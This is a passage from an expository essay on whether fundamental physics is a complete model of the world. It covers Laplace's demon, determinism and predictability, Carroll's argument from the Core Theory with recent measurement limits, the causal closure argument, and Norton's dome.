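# Whether physics can be a complete model of the world, and why agents need partial ones

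## What it would mean for physics to be a complete model of the world

Many physicists and philosophers hold that the most basic laws of physics cover everything that happens, in brains as much as in stars. Yet nobody runs a household or a business by computing with those laws. Whether physics is a complete model of the world is a separate question from how useful such a model would be to anyone living in it, and people often confuse the two.

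One way to predict when a litre of water on a stove will boil is to record the position and velocity of every molecule in the water (more than 10²⁵ of them), the pan and the flame, then apply the laws of motion in tiny steps until bubbles of vapour form. Another is to measure the water's temperature with a thermometer and its mass with a kitchen scale, then use the burner's power to calculate the time on paper. The molecular method, if anyone could carry it out, would also predict where on the bottom of the pan the first bubble appears, whereas the thermometer method gives only a rough time.

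Both methods rely on a world model, meaning anything an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. An agent here is a person, animal or machine that chooses actions to pursue goals and is itself part of the world. A cook's unwritten expectation that a lid will make water boil sooner is also a world model.

The molecular method uses a fundamental model, which describes things in terms of the most basic known particles, fields and laws, although strictly molecules are already above that level. The thermometer method uses a usable model, one that an agent can supply with data and compute in time to act on the answer. It is also a partial model, since it covers only some variables and leaves out the bubbles. In *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, Vastola (2020) similarly describes scientific models as imperfect representations that are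 good enough to answer a specific question to a chosen accuracy with limited computing power.

### Laplace's intellect

The best-known picture of a fundamental model in perfect working order comes from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which first appeared in 1814 and grew out of a lecture of 1795, imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and where everything was. If it could also analyse all these data, one formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. It would need four things:

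- The laws. The intellect must know the true rule by which the world changes from one moment to the next. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call this dynamical omniscience.
- The exact state. A state is a full specification of a system at one moment, at a chosen level of detail; for a cannonball leaving the gun, an example Bishop uses in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, it is the ball's position and velocity. Laplace listed only positions. *Strong Determinism* (2022) corrects him on this point and adds that the intellect also needs certain mathematical conditions at the edge of space.
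- Unlimited computation. It must be able to work out the state at any later time arbitrarily fast.
- A place from which to observe. Laplace did not discuss this. If the intellect sits inside the universe, its records take up part of the universe, so they must include a record of the records, and so on without end. Information Philosopher's *Laplace's Demon* raises this regress as an objection to the whole idea.

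The Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich described such a mind in 1758, before Laplace did. In *Was physics ever deterministic?*, van Strien (2021) reports that Boscovich's version was more careful than Laplace's. It included the velocities and required the forces to vary continuously, a condition that helps ensure the equations have only one solution.

Laplace wrote the passage to show the limits of human knowledge, although popular accounts often present it as a boast about what science will one day predict. In the same paragraph he said that the human mind will always remain infinitely removed from the intelligence he had described. Two pages later he argued that a molecule of air or vapour follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance, which is why we need probability. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog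 post on the passage, goes further and calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up to make this point.

One of Laplace's examples uses three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw from C, and a bystander who knows only this should put the chance of a black ball at one third. If the bystander learns that A holds white balls, the chance rises to one half. If the bystander then learns that B does too, the ball from C is certain to be black. The contents of C stayed the same, and only the bystander's information changed. Laplace thought a forecast of rain was uncertain in the same sense.

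### Fixing, knowing and predicting

Someone who calls physics complete might mean that physics determines what happens, that we know the relevant laws, or that an agent can use those laws to predict. These claims are easy to confuse, but Halley's comet, which Laplace discusses in the same chapter, shows how one can be true without another.

When Halley's comet terrified people across Europe in 1456, physics already fixed its path, but nobody knew the law of gravitation, which Newton published in 1687. By the 1750s astronomers had both the law and good observations of the comet's earlier visits. Edmond Halley had predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and moved the date of its closest approach to the sun to April 1759. The comet came about a month early, so all three claims held to within a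 month.

Astronomers know the law that governs a comet no telescope has yet detected, but they cannot predict when it will arrive because they lack its position and velocity. In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, Bricmont makes the same point with a clock locked in a drawer, which is unpredictable because nobody can see its hands, even though its mechanism is as regular as before. Prediction can also fail because the computation takes too long. If Clairaut had needed until 1760 to calculate the return of Halley's comet, it would have appeared before he finished. As Vastola notes, a prediction that takes longer than waiting for the event is worthless.

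People can make predictions without knowing the laws of physics. Cooks knew roughly how long a pan takes to boil well before anyone had a theory of heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Determinism* accordingly treats determinism and predictability by finite agents as logically unconnected.

Writers disagree about whether Laplace confused determinism with predictability. Murthy and Usha Devi (2026), in *Causality, determinism and predictability*, credit Henri Poincaré with seeing that the Laplacian view had conflated them, and say that Laplace assumed small errors in the starting data lead only to small errors in the forecast. Bricmont calls it a complete mistake to read a dream of perfect prediction into Laplace, and asks why, if Laplace had that dream, he would have stated determinism in a book about probability. Laplace's sentence about the human mind strongly supports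 Bricmont's reading as far as human prediction goes, but it does not show that Laplace foresaw how fast errors can grow.

### Determinism and chance

Determinism is the thesis that the laws and the complete state at one time fix the state at every other time. In symbols, if *x*₀ is the state now, the only possible state after a time *t* is *f*ₜ(*x*₀), where *f* is a fixed rule. Bishop compares a deterministic system to a film in which the same frames follow each time the projectionist starts it from the same frame.

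A description of the present must be complete to determine what happens later. The state of the pan alone does not determine when the water boils, since somebody may walk in and turn off the burner. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Mary stays outdoors because the star Sirius catches her eye. A month earlier, the light that reached her was still outside the solar system, so even a full description of the solar system at that time would not have determined what she did. If nothing travels faster than light, the description would have to cover a sphere one light-month in radius around her, and to determine the whole future it would have to cover all of space.

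A system can be deterministic and still be impossible to predict far ahead from measurements of finite precision. Bricmont gives the example of taking a number between 0 and 1, multiplying it by ten and discarding the whole-number part, repeatedly, so that 0.4718… becomes 0.718…, then 0.18…. The starting number determines every later one, but each step removes the leading digit, so someone who has measured the start to twenty decimal places cannot predict anything about the number after twenty steps. Measuring ten times more finely extends the prediction by only one step. This is a simple case of chaos, in which small differences between a system's starting states grow exponentially, here tenfold at each step.

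Determinism may also be false. In quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at small scales, an equation determines how the state of an isolated system changes over time, but that state generally fixes only the probabilities of measurement results, as Murthy and Usha Devi explain. Physicists dispute whether these probabilities are fundamental. Pilot-wave theories, which Bishop describes, add particles whose motion the quantum wave determines. These theories are deterministic and agree with experiment.

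Physics could be complete however this dispute is resolved. If the laws and the state fix only the chance that an atom will decay within the hour, physics could still be complete, as long as no further fact about the world would help predict whether it will. The claim that "physics fixes what happens" therefore needs the qualification "or at least the chances of it".

### From molecules to temperature

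Determinism connects one moment with another. Answering the boiling question also requires a connection between two descriptions of the same moment, because "boiling" and "temperature" do not appear in a list of molecular positions. Philosophers call this connection supervenience. A supervenes on B when A cannot differ without some difference in B. Temperature supervenes on the molecules in a pan of water, because two pans alike in every molecule cannot differ in temperature. The molecules do not supervene on temperature, since they can differ in countless ways while the temperature stays the same.

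The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so these supervene on the canvas's microscopic make-up. Price does not supervene on that make-up, because the copy will sell for far less at auction. Physics could still be complete, since price depends on who painted the picture and on what buyers believe. Anyone who thinks physics is complete will hold that price supervenes on a much larger physical state that includes the buyers and the painting's history.

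Supervenience is a modest claim. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as a pattern in which properties vary together, so that two tables, for example, cannot differ in solidity without differing in atomic structure. This doesn't provide a method for working out the solidity from the atoms, or explain why the two vary together. Someone can accept that everything about the pan supervenes on its molecules without knowing how to work out its properties from them.

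A cook can do without that derivation because of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed state with a summary that leaves out small or fast detail. Temperature is such a summary. Call the molecular state *x* and its temperature *g*(*x*). The molecular method computes the later *x* and then applies *g*. The thermometer method predicts the later temperature without using *x*, which works because the present temperature, the amount of water and the rate of heating are nearly enough to determine it.

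Not every summary has this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle that scatters the ball. An observer who records only which quarter of the table the ball is in, once every thirty seconds, gets a sequence that looks random. An observer who instead divides the table into two-centimetre squares and looks ten times a second sees a ball rolling in straight lines and bouncing. The ball obeys the same laws in both cases. The coarser record omits what an observer needs to predict the next entry, whereas the thermometer reading keeps most of what matters for the boil.

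### Which evidence bears on which claim

Evidence that physics fixes what happens is mostly indirect. Experience can at least make determinism more or less likely, so Van Kampen (1991) goes too far in arguing, in *Determinism and predictability*, that Laplace's determinism has no real content because it can be neither verified nor falsified. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery (2007) found that a coin tossed in precisely the same way, without outside interference, behaves identically each time. Such results make it more likely that the laws of coin-sized things are close to deterministic, but they cannot settle whether the underlying laws are. Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, discusses mathematical results on deterministic and chance-based models that yield the same observations, and concludes that choosing between them requires indirect evidence, such as how well each fits with other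 theories. The case therefore depends largely on philosophical argument about the laws physicists already have.

Van Strien's *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) traces Laplace's statement of determinism to two general principles: that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and that nature changes continuously. He could not have derived it from mechanics, because mathematicians had not yet proved the necessary theorem about unique solutions. Van Strien finds that determinism remained more an expectation than an established result among physicists for the rest of the nineteenth century.

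Whether we know the laws is an empirical question. Experimenters compare a proposed law's predictions with what their instruments record and look for disagreements. They can do this without deciding whether the world is deterministic, because a law that gives only probabilities can be tested in the same way.

Phenomena are predictable to different degrees, as Van Kampen also observed, and each has to be examined separately. Mathematicians can prove that some predictions are impossible for any machine inside the world it predicts, and physicists can estimate how much time and energy others would take. For the rest, forecasters have to make predictions and wait to see whether they come true. A cook who times fifty pans of water learns how far to trust the thermometer method on that stove, and learns it equally well whether the molecules follow deterministic or probabilistic laws.

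## Measurements showing that the laws of everyday matter are known

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists know all the laws of nature that apply in the conditions in which people live, although they do not yet have the complete set. If he is right, any difference in everyday life requires a difference in fields and particles that physicists already know.

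### The Core Theory and Carroll's argument

Carroll's list is the Core Theory, a name he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It combines the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles and every known force except gravity, with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It applies only where gravity is weak, so it covers falling apples and the orbits of planets but excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars.

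The theory describes fields, which have a value at every point in space. The energy of a quantum field comes in separate units, which detectors register as particles. Some fields correspond to matter, such as electrons and quarks. Others carry the forces: electromagnetism, gravity, and the strong and weak forces that act inside atomic nuclei. The Higgs field gives electrons and quarks their mass. Quarks bind into protons and neutrons, which form nuclei, which capture electrons to form atoms. Carroll writes that, apart from nuclear reactions, everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nuclei, interacting through electromagnetism and gravity.

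His argument has six steps:

1. The laws underlying everyday life very probably take the form of an effective quantum field theory. An effective theory is accurate within a stated range of energy or size and needs no knowledge of what lies beyond it.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with all the data from everyday conditions.
3. Within this framework, there are only two ways to change the Core Theory: change how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
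4. A change in the known fields large enough to matter would grossly violate what the framework leads physicists to expect, and experiments limit such changes.
5. Experiments also show that the particles of any new field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter in everyday life.
6. We therefore have good reason to believe that we know these laws completely.

Carroll does not claim to have a theory of everything, or to know what dark matter is (the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies). He also says that understanding particles is little help in understanding psychology or economics, and that his argument is not a proof. The argument still rules out astrology, for example, because no known force could let the positions of the planets at someone's birth shape that person's character. Whether the laws also settle every higher-level fact is a separate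 dispute.

### How an effective theory works

*The Hierarchy Problem* (Koren, 2020) introduces effective theories using the example of students rolling balls down ramps. The students can ignore the ball's atoms, Einstein's relativity and the expansion of the universe. With an atomic clock they would begin to see small departures from Newton's predictions, which they could correct with terms in powers of *v*/*c*, the ball's speed divided by the speed of light. At one metre per second this ratio is about three billionths, so each further power matters far less than the one before.

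Particle physicists do something similar with energy. Their calculations add up contributions from short-lived intermediate particles of every energy, including energies at which nobody knows the correct physics. The sums often come out infinite, so physicists stop them at a chosen energy, called the cutoff and written Λ.

Physics above the cutoff still affects physics below it, but over distances too short for low-energy particles to resolve, so the effects look like interactions at a single point. They alter the constants of the theory, such as the mass and charge of the electron, and add interaction terms. Experimenters measure the constants at low energy, so the measured values already include the effects of the unknown physics. A physicist who picks a different cutoff has to adjust the constants to match, and the predictions stay the same.

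The extra terms form an endless series, which would make the theory useless if they all mattered. Carroll shows why they do not with the potential energy of a single field φ:

*V*(φ) = ½*m*²φ² + *c*₃Λφ³ + *c*₄φ⁴ + (*c*₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (*c*₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here *m* is the mass of the field's particle and the *c*'s are plain numbers. In the units physicists use, φ has units of energy and every term must have units of energy to the fourth power, so the φ⁶ term must be divided by Λ². If the *c*'s are all near one, the φ⁶ term in a process of energy *E* is therefore only about (*E*/Λ)² times as large as the φ⁴ term. The Core Theory already contains every term that its symmetries allow and that does not shrink in this way.

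### Everyday energies and tested energies

Physicists measure the energy of particles in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. The energy of each colliding particle is what matters here, since a large object's total energy can be enormous even when its particles barely disturb one another. A proton in a speeding bullet has a kinetic energy of about 0.01 eV. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV. Fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen into helium releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV.

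Carroll sets the top of the everyday range at 10⁹ eV, which is high enough to include the nuclear reactions that power the sun. He puts the cutoff at 10¹¹ eV. Protons at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's accelerator, collide with a total energy of 10¹³ eV, but their constituents share this energy, so 10¹¹ eV is a reasonable figure for the individual collisions that physicists have explored thoroughly.

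At the top of the everyday energy range, *E*/Λ is one hundredth and the φ⁶ term is about ten thousand times smaller than the φ⁴ term. In chemistry, at around 10 eV, it is 10²⁰ times smaller.

Older theories did not indicate where they would fail. Astronomers who tested Newton's law of gravity on the planets could not tell from the law itself whether it would break down for strong gravity, weak gravity or fast-moving bodies. They learned by observation that it fails where gravity is strong, as in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. An effective theory includes the limits within which it is expected to work, so Carroll can argue that the Core Theory will hold in everyday situations that nobody has tested individually.

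This reasoning assumes that the *c*'s are near one, and a similar assumption fails badly in two known cases. Weinberg (2021), in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, points out that the mass of the Higgs particle and the energy of empty space should both be enormous, because their terms grow with the cutoff. Both are far smaller, and nobody knows why. Koren suggests that gravity may cause effective field theory itself to break down, which could explain why the LHC has not found the new particles many theorists expected.

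These failures damage Carroll's case less than they might seem to. Physicists can measure the Higgs mass and put it into the theory without understanding why it is small. One of the shrinking terms would need a gigantic coefficient to upset everyday predictions, and experimenters look for such coefficients directly. *Combined effective field theory interpretation of Higgs boson, electroweak vector boson* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) set limits on the leading terms by fitting seven sets of LHC measurements together with older data from electron colliders. *Constraining new physics effective interactions via a global fit* (De Blas, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) did the same with a wider range of particle data.

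Physicists have probably seen one of the extra terms already. Neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything, have no mass in the original Standard Model, but experiments show that they have a very small one. Weinberg interprets this mass as a correction of order *E*/*M*, where *M* is the energy at which a deeper theory takes over. He expects *M* to be between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ eV, far above Carroll's cautious cutoff.

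### Searches for unknown particles

An undiscovered particle could in principle pass through ordinary matter and affect it, perhaps in the brain. Carroll compares this possibility with neutrinos, which constantly stream through everyone. Only about one neutrino interacts with an atom in a given person's body over a lifetime. A new particle would have to interact far more strongly than neutrinos do to matter in daily life.

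Such a particle would also show up in colliders, because of a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X can push on an electron by exchanging some carrier Y. The same mathematics gives the rate at which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate into a Y that turns into an X and an anti-X. So any particle that can disturb electrons can also be produced by colliding electrons with positrons with enough energy.

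The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN before the LHC, tested this with the Z boson, a heavy carrier of the weak force. A Z decays almost at once, and each additional kind of particle it can decay into shortens its lifetime. A shorter lifetime widens the range of collision energies that produce Zs and lowers the peak in the number of visible decays, as *The third family of neutrinos* (2018) explains. Physicists can therefore count types of particle that leave no trace in the detector.

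Physicists express the result as a number of light neutrino species. The Particle Data Group (2025), which compiles particle measurements, divides the rate of invisible decays by the rate of decays into one type of charged particle, such as electrons. The Standard Model gives a ratio of 1.991 for each neutrino species, and the LEP experiments found a total ratio of about 5.94. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of species. Carroll quotes the combined result as 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which is close to the three species in the Core Theory but two standard deviations below it.

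Most of that shortfall came from an error in counting collisions. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) shows that the oncoming beam bent the paths of the particles used to monitor the collision rate, which led experimenters to underestimate the rate by about 0.1 per cent. *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP* (2019) adds a better calculation of the monitoring process and arrives at 2.9963 ± 0.0074 neutrino species. The correction strengthens Carroll's argument. A fourth species that interacted like a neutrino would have put the count more than 130 standard deviations from the measured value. This rules out unknown particles that are lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, half the mass of the Z, and interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do.

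Particles heavier than about 10¹¹ eV could be beyond the reach of accelerators, but they would have to be rare. If they were common, their total mass would exceed that of dark matter, and astronomers would have noticed. From this Carroll calculates that a litre of space in the solar system contains at most about 3 × 10¹¹ eV of such particles. If each particle has a mass of 10¹² eV, that is at most one in every three litres, too few to make any difference to a pan of water.

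### Limits on a fifth force

A field could also escape particle searches if it acted very weakly on each particle but added up over many of them, as gravity does. Physicists call such a possibility a fifth force. To look for one, they measure the attraction between two objects at a distance *r* and compare it with Newton's law. Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, write the gravitational energy with a possible extra force as

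*V*(*r*) = *V*ₙ(*r*) [1 + α e^(−*r*/λ)]

where *V*ₙ is Newton's value, α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is its range. Beyond that range the force fades quickly.

The torsion balance is the most sensitive instrument over distances from a micrometre to a metre. Its masses hang from a thin fibre that twists when something attracts them. At shorter distances, stray electrical forces swamp the signal, so physicists use other methods. The methods and the strength limit at a centimetre given below come from Murata and colleagues, and the other strength limits come from Carroll.

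| Range of the force | Method with the strongest limits | Strength still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | Scattering slow neutrons | Less than a millionth of electromagnetism |
| 1 micrometre | Forces between very close surfaces; torsion balances | Up to 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
| 0.1 millimetres | Torsion balances | Weaker than gravity |
| 1 centimetre | Torsion balances | Less than a ten-thousandth of gravity |

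The limit at one micrometre allows a new force a billion times as strong as gravity, but even that would be very weak between small objects. Carroll argues that leftover electrical forces between atoms would overwhelm it, even in matter whose positive and negative charges mostly cancel. At ranges above 0.1 millimetres, a new force would be weaker than the gravitational pull between two people, which neither can feel.

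Carroll took his limits from a review published in 2009, and experimenters have tightened them since. Physicists at the University of Washington brought the masses in a torsion balance to within 52 micrometres of each other. One theory of extra dimensions predicts a force about four times as strong as gravity. Murata and colleagues conclude that the experimental results roughly exclude this force at ranges above ten micrometres, about the width of a small human cell.

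### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent test used hydrogen, the simplest atom and a component of water. In *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026) sent a cold beam of hydrogen atoms through laser light and measured the frequency at which the electron jumps between two energy levels. After 3,155 scans, they obtained 730,690,248,610.79 kilohertz, with an uncertainty of 0.48 kilohertz. The Standard Model prediction is the same to two decimal places, with an uncertainty of 0.23 kilohertz. The comparison tests the theory to 0.7 parts per trillion.

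Their result also helped to settle a puzzle that dated from 2010. The size of the proton slightly shifts hydrogen's energy levels, so physicists can calculate the size from the levels. When they replaced the electron with a muon, a heavier and short-lived relative, they found a smaller proton than measurements on ordinary hydrogen had suggested. The mismatch could have meant that the theory of how light and matter interact was missing something, which would have undermined Carroll's case at the energies of ordinary chemistry. The new measurement on ordinary hydrogen gives a radius of 0.8406 ± 0.0015 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), which agrees with the muon value.

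The muon's magnetism remains a less certain test. In *Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) report the world average after Fermilab's final results, with an uncertainty of about one part in eight million. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (2025), they say that the theoretical prediction must become four times more precise to make full use of the experiment. Aliberti et al. (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, note one obstacle, which is that different ways of estimating the contribution of quarks from collision data disagree. A real discrepancy between prediction and measurement would be important for particle physics, but it would hardly affect everyday matter, since muons decay within millionths of a second and ordinary atoms contain none.

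At higher energies, recent results have mostly narrowed the room for new physics. *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay* (Feldman, 2026) reports that an LHC experiment has found signs of an extremely rare decay of a short-lived particle, and that the measurement constrains theories beyond the Standard Model. *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (Particle Data Group, 2026) lists 3,200 new measurements, including major exclusions for supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. Finding such partners would have extended the Standard Model at high energies without changing its predictions for ordinary matter.

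### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Carroll relies on the idea that the Core Theory holds within a range of energies, regardless of what happens at higher ones. Schneider (2024), in *Spacetime emergence*, questions what justifies physicists in talking about such ranges, or "regimes". If they already had a theory covering all energies, they could derive its low-energy part and prove that the rest does not interfere. But they developed the Core Theory starting from low energies and treat it as part of something they have not found, so the question "regimes of what?" remains open.

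Schneider directs his question at general relativity, whose descriptions include facts about the universe as a whole, such as whether space is closed. But the question also applies to Carroll, who has no deeper theory from which to derive the Core Theory. Carroll's answer relies on Weinberg's argument that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, describes particles at those energies, and does not allow experiments far apart to affect each other's results. Carroll concedes that nobody has proved this rigorously.

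The argument therefore assumes the framework, which is a weaker assumption than a particular deeper theory. Physicists have tested quantum mechanics and relativity very accurately on their own, and the measured hydrogen frequencies match the predicted ones whether or not anyone accepts the idea of a regime. Carroll needs the framework to extend the argument from what experimenters have measured to everyday situations they have not.

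Some philosophers doubt that there is a final theory for the Core Theory to approximate. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) describes Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber's view that physics may offer only a never-ending tower of effective theories, each with its own basic laws. Weinberg thought there was a deeper theory, possibly a string theory, but expected the Standard Model to survive as an approximation, much as astronomers still use Newton's mechanics for the solar system. Carroll's claim about everyday life is compatible with either view, since it requires only one level of the tower to be complete within its range. An endless tower would, however, rule out a single fundamental model of the whole world.

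The physicist Don Page (2020) raises a more direct challenge in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, writing that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. Experimenters have tested it with atomic beams, colliders and hanging weights. To extend the results to brains, Carroll assumes that the force an object produces is the sum of the forces from its particles. He admits that a force could depend on how the particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it and a cantaloupe would not. Carroll knows of no careful investigation of this. He also allows that the seemingly random results of quantum measurements could follow a hidden pattern, or that the world might not be entirely physical.

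The evidence about brains is indirect, as Page says, but strong. Brains contain the same kinds of atoms as other matter, and their chemistry involves the same few electronvolts per reaction. As Carroll insists, anyone who thinks brains are an exception has to say exactly how the equations should change. That change would also have to leave the hydrogen atom's frequency the same to within a part in a trillion.

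## Arguments over whether those laws settle everything that happens

Even if the Core Theory correctly describes every particle in a brain, a decision to stand up or a rule of chess might have physical effects of its own and help determine what the brain does. Philosophers who deny this usually rely on the causal closure argument, versions of which have appeared since the 1950s.

### The causal closure argument

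The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Thoughts and decisions have physical effects.
3. These effects do not routinely have two independent causes.
4. Therefore thoughts and decisions are not separate from their physical causes.

Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, illustrates the argument with someone who decides to lift an arm. The decision makes the arm rise, but by the first premise the movement also has a complete physical cause, presumably the firing of neurons. Some events have two independent causes, as when a bullet and a bolt of lightning hit a man at the same moment and either alone would have killed him. But the arm would have stayed down without the decision, so Papineau concludes that the decision and the firing neurons must in some sense be the same cause.

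The words "in some sense" matter because two people worried about the future need not share any pattern of molecules. Papineau requires only that worry supervene on the physical state of the person and their surroundings.

Epiphenomenalists avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second premise. They hold that brains produce conscious experiences, but that these experiences have no effects. On this view, feeling thirsty never causes anyone to go to the fridge, and Papineau rejects the view for this reason. Physics would still settle every bodily movement, but experiences would depend on additional laws connecting brains with minds, so the laws of physics alone would not settle everything.

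The philosopher Justin Tiehen objects that the argument may be circular. If the only reason to believe the first premise is that everything is physical, the premise cannot help prove that everything is physical. Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, replies that the support for the premise comes from physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience.

### The evidence for the first premise

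In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), Papineau argues that opinion about the first premise has followed the science of the day. In the early seventeenth century, most physicists thought that bodies change their motion only when other bodies hit them, which left a non-material mind no way to move anything. But René Descartes believed that nature conserves the total amount of motion (mass times speed) and not its direction, so a mind could steer particles in the brain's pineal gland without changing their speed. Gottfried Leibniz ruled this out by pointing out that nature conserves momentum, which includes direction.

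Isaac Newton's physics again allowed for minds to affect matter, because it set no limit on the kinds of force that might exist. His early followers added vital and mental forces to gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is conserved. A mental force could still store energy and release it later, an idea that survives in the phrase "nervous energy", but it would have to obey a strict law that kept it from creating energy. Twentieth-century physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required forces unknown outside living bodies.

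The first premise cannot be deduced from the conservation of energy alone, although *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* notes that some writers try. Cucu and Pitts (2019) show why the deduction fails in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*. A theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918 implies that energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times. A non-physical mind that pushed on a neuron at a particular moment would break this uniformity, so the theorem would not apply there. Anyone who insists that brains conserve energy is therefore already assuming that no such mind acts on them.

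Cucu and Pitts compare energy with the number of people in a room, which changes only when somebody walks through a door. Whether the energy in a brain changes only by flowing in or out is an empirical question, and they conclude that a good objection to non-physical minds has to come from studying brains.

The physiological evidence therefore matters most. Papineau adds that if thoughts moved matter in ways physics could not explain, physicists could find anomalies inside people's heads without building expensive accelerators. This is a good argument against large mental forces but a weaker one against tiny forces, where the case still rests on indirect evidence from atoms outside brains.

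The first premise also requires a definition of "physical". The premise is probably false if the word refers to today's physics, which is incomplete, and nobody knows what a perfect future physics would contain. Papineau defines physics as whatever is needed to explain effects such as falling stones and moving arms, and makes the empirical claim that thoughts will not be among the things needed. Carroll's argument allows a more definite definition, at least for everyday conditions, in which the physical things are the fields of the Core Theory.

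### Whether the laws fix outcomes or only chances

The first premise refers to sufficient causes, which quantum mechanics may not supply. Suppose a physicist prepares a silver atom so that, according to quantum mechanics, a magnet is equally likely to deflect it up or down. The three main accounts of quantum mechanics disagree about whether anything determines which way it goes.

In collapse accounts, the atom's quantum state jumps at random to "up" or "down", and earlier conditions determine only the probability of each result. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a version in 1986 in which such jumps are part of the laws and happen whether or not anyone makes a measurement.

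In the many-worlds account, which Hugh Everett introduced in 1957, no jump occurs. The atom, the detector and the physicist enter a combined state with two branches. In one branch the physicist sees "up", and in the other "down". The laws fix the whole branching state, so the account is deterministic. But before the experiment, the question "Which result will I see?" has no single answer, and the physicist can only give each branch a weight of one half. Philosophers dispute whether these weights are chances.

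In pilot-wave theories, the atom always has an exact position, and a wave guides it. In a simple version of the experiment, the atom goes up if it starts in the upper half of the beam and down if it starts in the lower half. The laws and the complete state therefore fix the result. The physicist must still give "up" a probability of one half because, under the theory, no one can learn the starting position accurately enough to do better.

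*Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several wordings of the first premise, including one of Papineau's that can fit all three accounts. It requires physical effects to have "complete" physical causes, which, given the laws, are enough to fix the chances of those effects. Along these lines, the thesis becomes that the physical laws and the complete physical state at one time fix the chance of every later physical event, and that no other fact about that time would improve the prediction. In pilot-wave theories, every chance is then zero or one. In many-worlds, branch weights replace chances.

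The closure argument still holds after this change. Suppose that, according to physics, a channel in a nerve cell has a 30 per cent chance of opening in the next millisecond. If a non-physical decision raised the chance to 31 per cent without any physical difference beforehand, physics would not have fixed the chance after all. Friedrich Beck and John Eccles proposed in 1992 that minds act on brains through quantum uncertainty, without using energy. Cucu and Pitts say that quantum mechanics, if anything, makes belief in such minds easier to defend. It would make a small influence hard to detect, since an experimenter would need about 19,000 trials to tell 31 per cent from 30 per cent at three standard deviations. But any influence on the odds, however small, would contradict the restated premise.

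### Norton's dome

Determinism can also fail in Newton's mechanics, without any quantum chance. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a frictionless dome with a ball, treated as a single point, resting on top. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height

*h* = (2/3*g*) *r*^(3/2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The slope is then √*r*/*g*, and gravity accelerates the ball along the surface by *g* times the slope. In suitable units, Newton's second law becomes

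*r*″ = √*r*

where *r*″ is the ball's acceleration. One solution is *r* = 0 at all times, so the ball rests on top forever. In another, the ball rests until some time *T* and then moves according to

*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144

The speed, which is the rate of change of *r*, is (*t* − *T*)³/36. The acceleration, which is the rate of change of the speed, is (*t* − *T*)²/12. The square root of *r* is also (*t* − *T*)²/12, so the equation holds. At time *T* the position, speed and acceleration are all zero, so the motion joins smoothly onto the rest before it. If the units are metres and seconds, the ball is 7 millimetres from the top one second after *T* and 1.8 metres from it four seconds after *T*.

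The equation holds for any value of *T*, and nothing about the ball beforehand indicates which value will occur. The equation also assigns no probabilities to the values. The dome therefore contradicts the restated thesis as well as the original, whereas quantum mechanics contradicts only the original.

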